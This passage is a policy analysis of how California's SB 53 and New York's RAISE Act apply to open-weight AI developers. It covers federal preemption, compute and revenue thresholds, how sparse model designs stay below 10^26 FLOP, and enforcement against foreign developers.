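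Congress is the more serious threat to both laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states. Transparency and incident reporting are most of what remains in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Whether the bill would cancel them may depend on the word "new," since California's law is already in force and New York's has been enacted.

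Industry groups want a single national standard. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told a panel on 1 December that conflicting rules hurt smaller businesses most. That complaint applies less to these two laws than to most, because New York copied so much of California's text. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

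The November elections have made broad preemption less likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). To enact a law, they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to reach two-thirds in each house. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," under which a state law would survive if it protected the public more than the federal one. Under that proposal, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive if Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline.

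The three areas in the FRONTIER Act (transparency, audits and incident reports) are an awkward choice for open-weight developers because they don't include release bans. As Broadband Breakfast describes the bill, Congress could stop states from requiring the disclosures that most open-weight developers can accept, while leaving states free to pass the kind of ban that New York has just dropped.

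## Which open-weight developers the two laws reach

Unless Congress overrides them, SB 53 and the RAISE Act will define the developers they cover in the same way from January 2027. A frontier developer is one that uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and a large frontier developer also has revenue above $500 million. Most open-weight developers seem to fall below the compute threshold, at least with the models they publish, although several of them are very wealthy.

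### Who has crossed 10^26 FLOP

During the fight over SB 1047, both sides could say that no known model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, now lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed that threshold. It estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Both models were closed at release.

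These are estimates, and Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures depend on public statements by xAI that "are often vague." Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is even less certain. Epoch AI marks it speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify when it recommends changes. The current compute test is hard for outsiders to verify because only the developer knows the true number.

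The table applies both tests to eight developers of open-weight models.

| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Resulting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10^25. Muse Spark Open: unknown | Far above $500 million | Full duties for any model above 10^26 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b: about 3 × 10^24. Closed models: very probably above 10^26 | Far above $500 million | Full duties for its closed frontier models, almost none for gpt-oss |
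| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (2024): about 1.8 × 10^25. Newer models: uncertain | Far above $500 million | Full duties for any model above 10^26 |
| Mistral | Large 4: unknown | Uncertain | Probably none |
| DeepSeek | V3 (2024): about 3.3 × 10^24. Newer models: uncertain | Unknown | Probably none |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (2025): about 3 × 10^24. Kimi K3: uncertain | Uncertain | Probably none |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash (2025): about 2.4 × 10^24. Newer models: uncertain | Far above $500 million | Probably none, but full duties for any model above 10^26 |
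| Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle | OLMo 2 32B (2025): about 1.2 × 10^24 | Almost certainly below $500 million | None |

Meta published its own compute total for Llama. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations assuming 40% utilization. The other totals are estimates that multiply each developer's reported parameters by its reported training tokens and then by six, the usual number of operations per parameter per token. For most of these companies the total is for an older model, so "probably none" is a judgment based on how much more compute they would have needed to reach the threshold. DeepSeek, for example, would have needed a training run 30 times as large as V3's.

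The revenue test is hard to apply to private companies. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, but neither figure is revenue. A company valued at forty times the threshold can still have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer.

Affiliates' revenue also counts toward a developer's total. GovBuddy's text of SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. DeepSeek's founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total. Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) refers to "Alibaba's Moonshot AI." If Alibaba controlled Moonshot, that would settle Moonshot's status, but a minority stake doesn't necessarily amount to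 control, which the statute doesn't define.

### A covered company's uncovered models

Both laws attach their main duties to frontier models, so a large frontier developer can still publish an open-weight model that carries hardly any duties. OpenAI is the clearest case. It very probably has to publish and follow a framework because it developed GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI groups with Grok 3 in scale. But training gpt-oss-120b took about 3% of the computation set as the threshold for a frontier model. OpenAI could release a successor of the same size without a transparency report, and under SB 53 it is only "encouraged" to report serious incidents involving such a model.

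The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk to include risks from any foundation model, while its disclosure rules count only risks from frontier models. If an OpenAI employee responsible for such risks reasonably believed that a small open-weight model could give expert help with a biological weapon, the company couldn't punish that employee for telling the Attorney General, even though it wouldn't have to publish a report on the model. The protection applies only if the employer is a frontier developer, so an employee with the same concern at a company that had never crossed the training threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

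There is also a gap for models that exceed the threshold. Developers increasingly offer a model through an API first and publish the weights later. Mistral let customers use Large 4 from 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Meta had been offering Muse Spark for six months before CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported an open-weight version on 15 October. SB 53 requires a transparency report before a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model." A model that customers have used for months isn't obviously new, and publishing its weights doesn't modify it. On that reading, the developer could write its report for the API release and owe nothing further when it published the weights, even though it couldn't recall the model after that.

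A large developer would have some trouble relying on this. Its framework must cover how it reviews safeguards when deciding to deploy, and publishing weights is a new deployment under the statute's definition. If the developer commits in its framework to a review at that point, it has to carry it out. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release, according to Mint, which might make it a substantially modified version. But SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. New York copied this language, as the law firm Wiley shows in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the question will arise in both states. DIGIT, New York's new office, could answer it by rule.

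### Why sparse models stay below the threshold

Many of the strongest open-weight models now use a design called mixture of experts, which greatly reduces the computation needed for a model of a given size. The developer divides much of the model into groups of parameters called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token, along with one that is always active. Mistral (2026) reports 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 52 billion are active.

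The number of active parameters determines the training compute. At six operations per active parameter per token, Large 4 uses about 3.1 × 10^11 operations for each token of training:

- 10^26 ÷ (6 × 52 billion) is about 320 trillion tokens.
- If all 1.05 trillion parameters were active, the model would cross at about 16 trillion tokens.

By the same formula, Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A dense model the size of Large 4 would therefore have crossed the threshold with roughly as much data as Meta was using in 2024. The sparse version would need 20 times as much. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters and 42 billion active, would need about 400 trillion tokens to cross it. gpt-oss-120b is also sparse, with about 5 billion active parameters, so it would need more than 3,000 trillion, compared with 139 trillion if every parameter were active.

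The formula slightly understates the total because it omits the computation that relates each token to the others in a long document. That computation grows with the length of the text and is not trivial for models that accept a million tokens at once, but it is very unlikely to make the total ten times larger.

Later training, including reinforcement learning, also counts toward the total. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a scoring system rewards the better attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make such attempts more likely. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six more, for a total of about eight. The laws don't specify whether producing the attempts is part of the "computing for" reinforcement learning, but excluding it would be odd, since the method can't work without those attempts.

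Suppose Mistral had trained Large 4 on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure:

- The first stage would take 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.
- An equal amount of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.9 × 10^25.
- To reach 10^26, the model would have to produce and learn from about 220 trillion tokens of its own attempts.

Reinforcement learning can account for a larger share of a training budget than of the operations performed, because chips tend to sit idle more of the time than in the first stage of training. A company could therefore double its training spending without doubling the operations counted under the laws. But developers are putting more computation into reinforcement learning every year, and a count that left it out would soon miss much of what makes a model capable.

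Distillation is another way to stay below the threshold, since neither law clearly adds the teacher model's computation to the student's. A developer has several lawful ways to publish a strong model without crossing 10^26 operations, and it might choose any of them anyway to save money.

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. A sparse model such as Mistral's Large 4 would cross that line if trained on about 32 trillion tokens. The EU relaxes some duties for freely licensed models, but not for those it classes as posing systemic risk. According to news.at, Mistral does not say in its documents how it classifies Large 4.

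### Enforcing the laws against a foreign developer

Suppose a foreign company with $1 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and posts the weights on Hugging Face without publishing a framework or a transparency report. American cloud companies then sell access to the model. The foreign company has broken both laws, if they apply to it.

As written, both laws probably reach foreign developers of open-weight models. SB 53 has no exception for foreign companies. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, and a copy running on a server in Manhattan seems to be operating in the state, regardless of who put it there.

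A state's courts also need power over the defendant, which the US Constitution allows only if the company has enough connection with the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear a claim against a British manufacturer over an injury in the state. The manufacturer had sold its machines through an independent American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey specifically. A developer that leaves hosting to others could argue that it is in the same position, but the argument would be much weaker if it also sold to customers in the state. Mistral charges for access to Large 4 through its own API, so New York customers would give it a clear connection with the state.

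Licensing terms also affect a state's reach, because a foreign developer that gives its model away more freely has fewer connections with any state and less money there. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* contrasts Meta's license, which requires companies with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling access, with the permissive licenses DeepSeek uses. Mistral also requires a commercial license from anyone who offers Large 4 as a service. If Mistral signs such agreements with hosts in California, it gains contracts and income there that a court can cite as connections to the state. DeepSeek doesn't need to know who its hosts are.

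A state would then have difficulty collecting a penalty from a foreign company, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. It could realistically collect only from property or payments in the United States. It would also have to prove the company's compute and revenue, perhaps from documents held abroad. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in either state.

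The hosts are easier to find, but they have no duties under either law. Mint lists Baseten, Groq and Together AI among the companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft among those that supply the weights. Neither law makes a company the frontier developer of a model it hosts but didn't train. SB 53 provides for civil penalties against the developer and doesn't authorize the state to order a host to remove anything. New York's daily fine for operating a model without a current disclosure would probably fail against a host for the same reason it would against a hospital.

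New York's registration requirement gives it one enforcement tool that California lacks, because failure to register is simple to prove. A foreign company may register because the banks or public agencies it wants as customers ask it to, but a company that only publishes weights doesn't have that incentive.

### The September 2026 laws on auditors

Neither of the two California laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 closes these gaps. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, under which the state will designate independent organizations to assess AI risks, with criteria due by 2028. That law doesn't mention open weights or require developers to undergo an audit. An audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of a model, which could help a business that has fine-tuned a downloaded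 model as well as the original developer. The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors, according to CIO Dive. Its duties fall on the auditors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 description, so it makes no direct difference whether the model they examine is open or closed.

### An exemption or a gap

California's legislature meant to leave some developers out of SB 53. It wrote in the bill's findings that it wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." Leaving out a laboratory like Ai2 is sensible because Ai2 publishes its training data and code along with its weights, so a short report would tell outsiders almost nothing new.

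The exemption also makes sense if open-weight models follow closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind on its general capability index. In hacking, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap at six to seven months, a little wider than the British institute's estimate in July. If a dangerous skill appears first in a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the developer has to describe how it assessed the risk, which gives the state and the public some warning before an open model has the same skill.

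But the warning concerns a different model, so it doesn't show whether the open model has the same skill, whether its developer filtered the training data, or how easily someone could remove its refusals. Mistral says that Large 4 declines 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. The refusal rate doesn't cover retrained copies. If Large 4 is below the threshold, neither state can require Mistral to publish anything more informative.

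The exemption also doesn't fit its stated purpose very well. Xiaomi, Nvidia and Meta aren't small, and the revenue test would give each of them the full set of duties. The compute test excludes any of their open-weight models that fall outside the laws, and it doesn't consider what a model can do or how much its developer can afford. For these companies, the result looks much more like a gap than an exemption. According to news.at, Chinese open-weight models also rank above Mistral's on the index Mistral cites, so some of the most capable open releases come from developers the states would have the most trouble regulating, even if the thresholds covered them.

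The gap may narrow without any change in the law. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, DeepSeek's training runs would pass 10^26 operations in February 2027, counting from V3, and Moonshot's would in September 2027, counting from Kimi K2. American limits on chip exports could delay that, and sparser model designs give both companies less reason to use that much compute.
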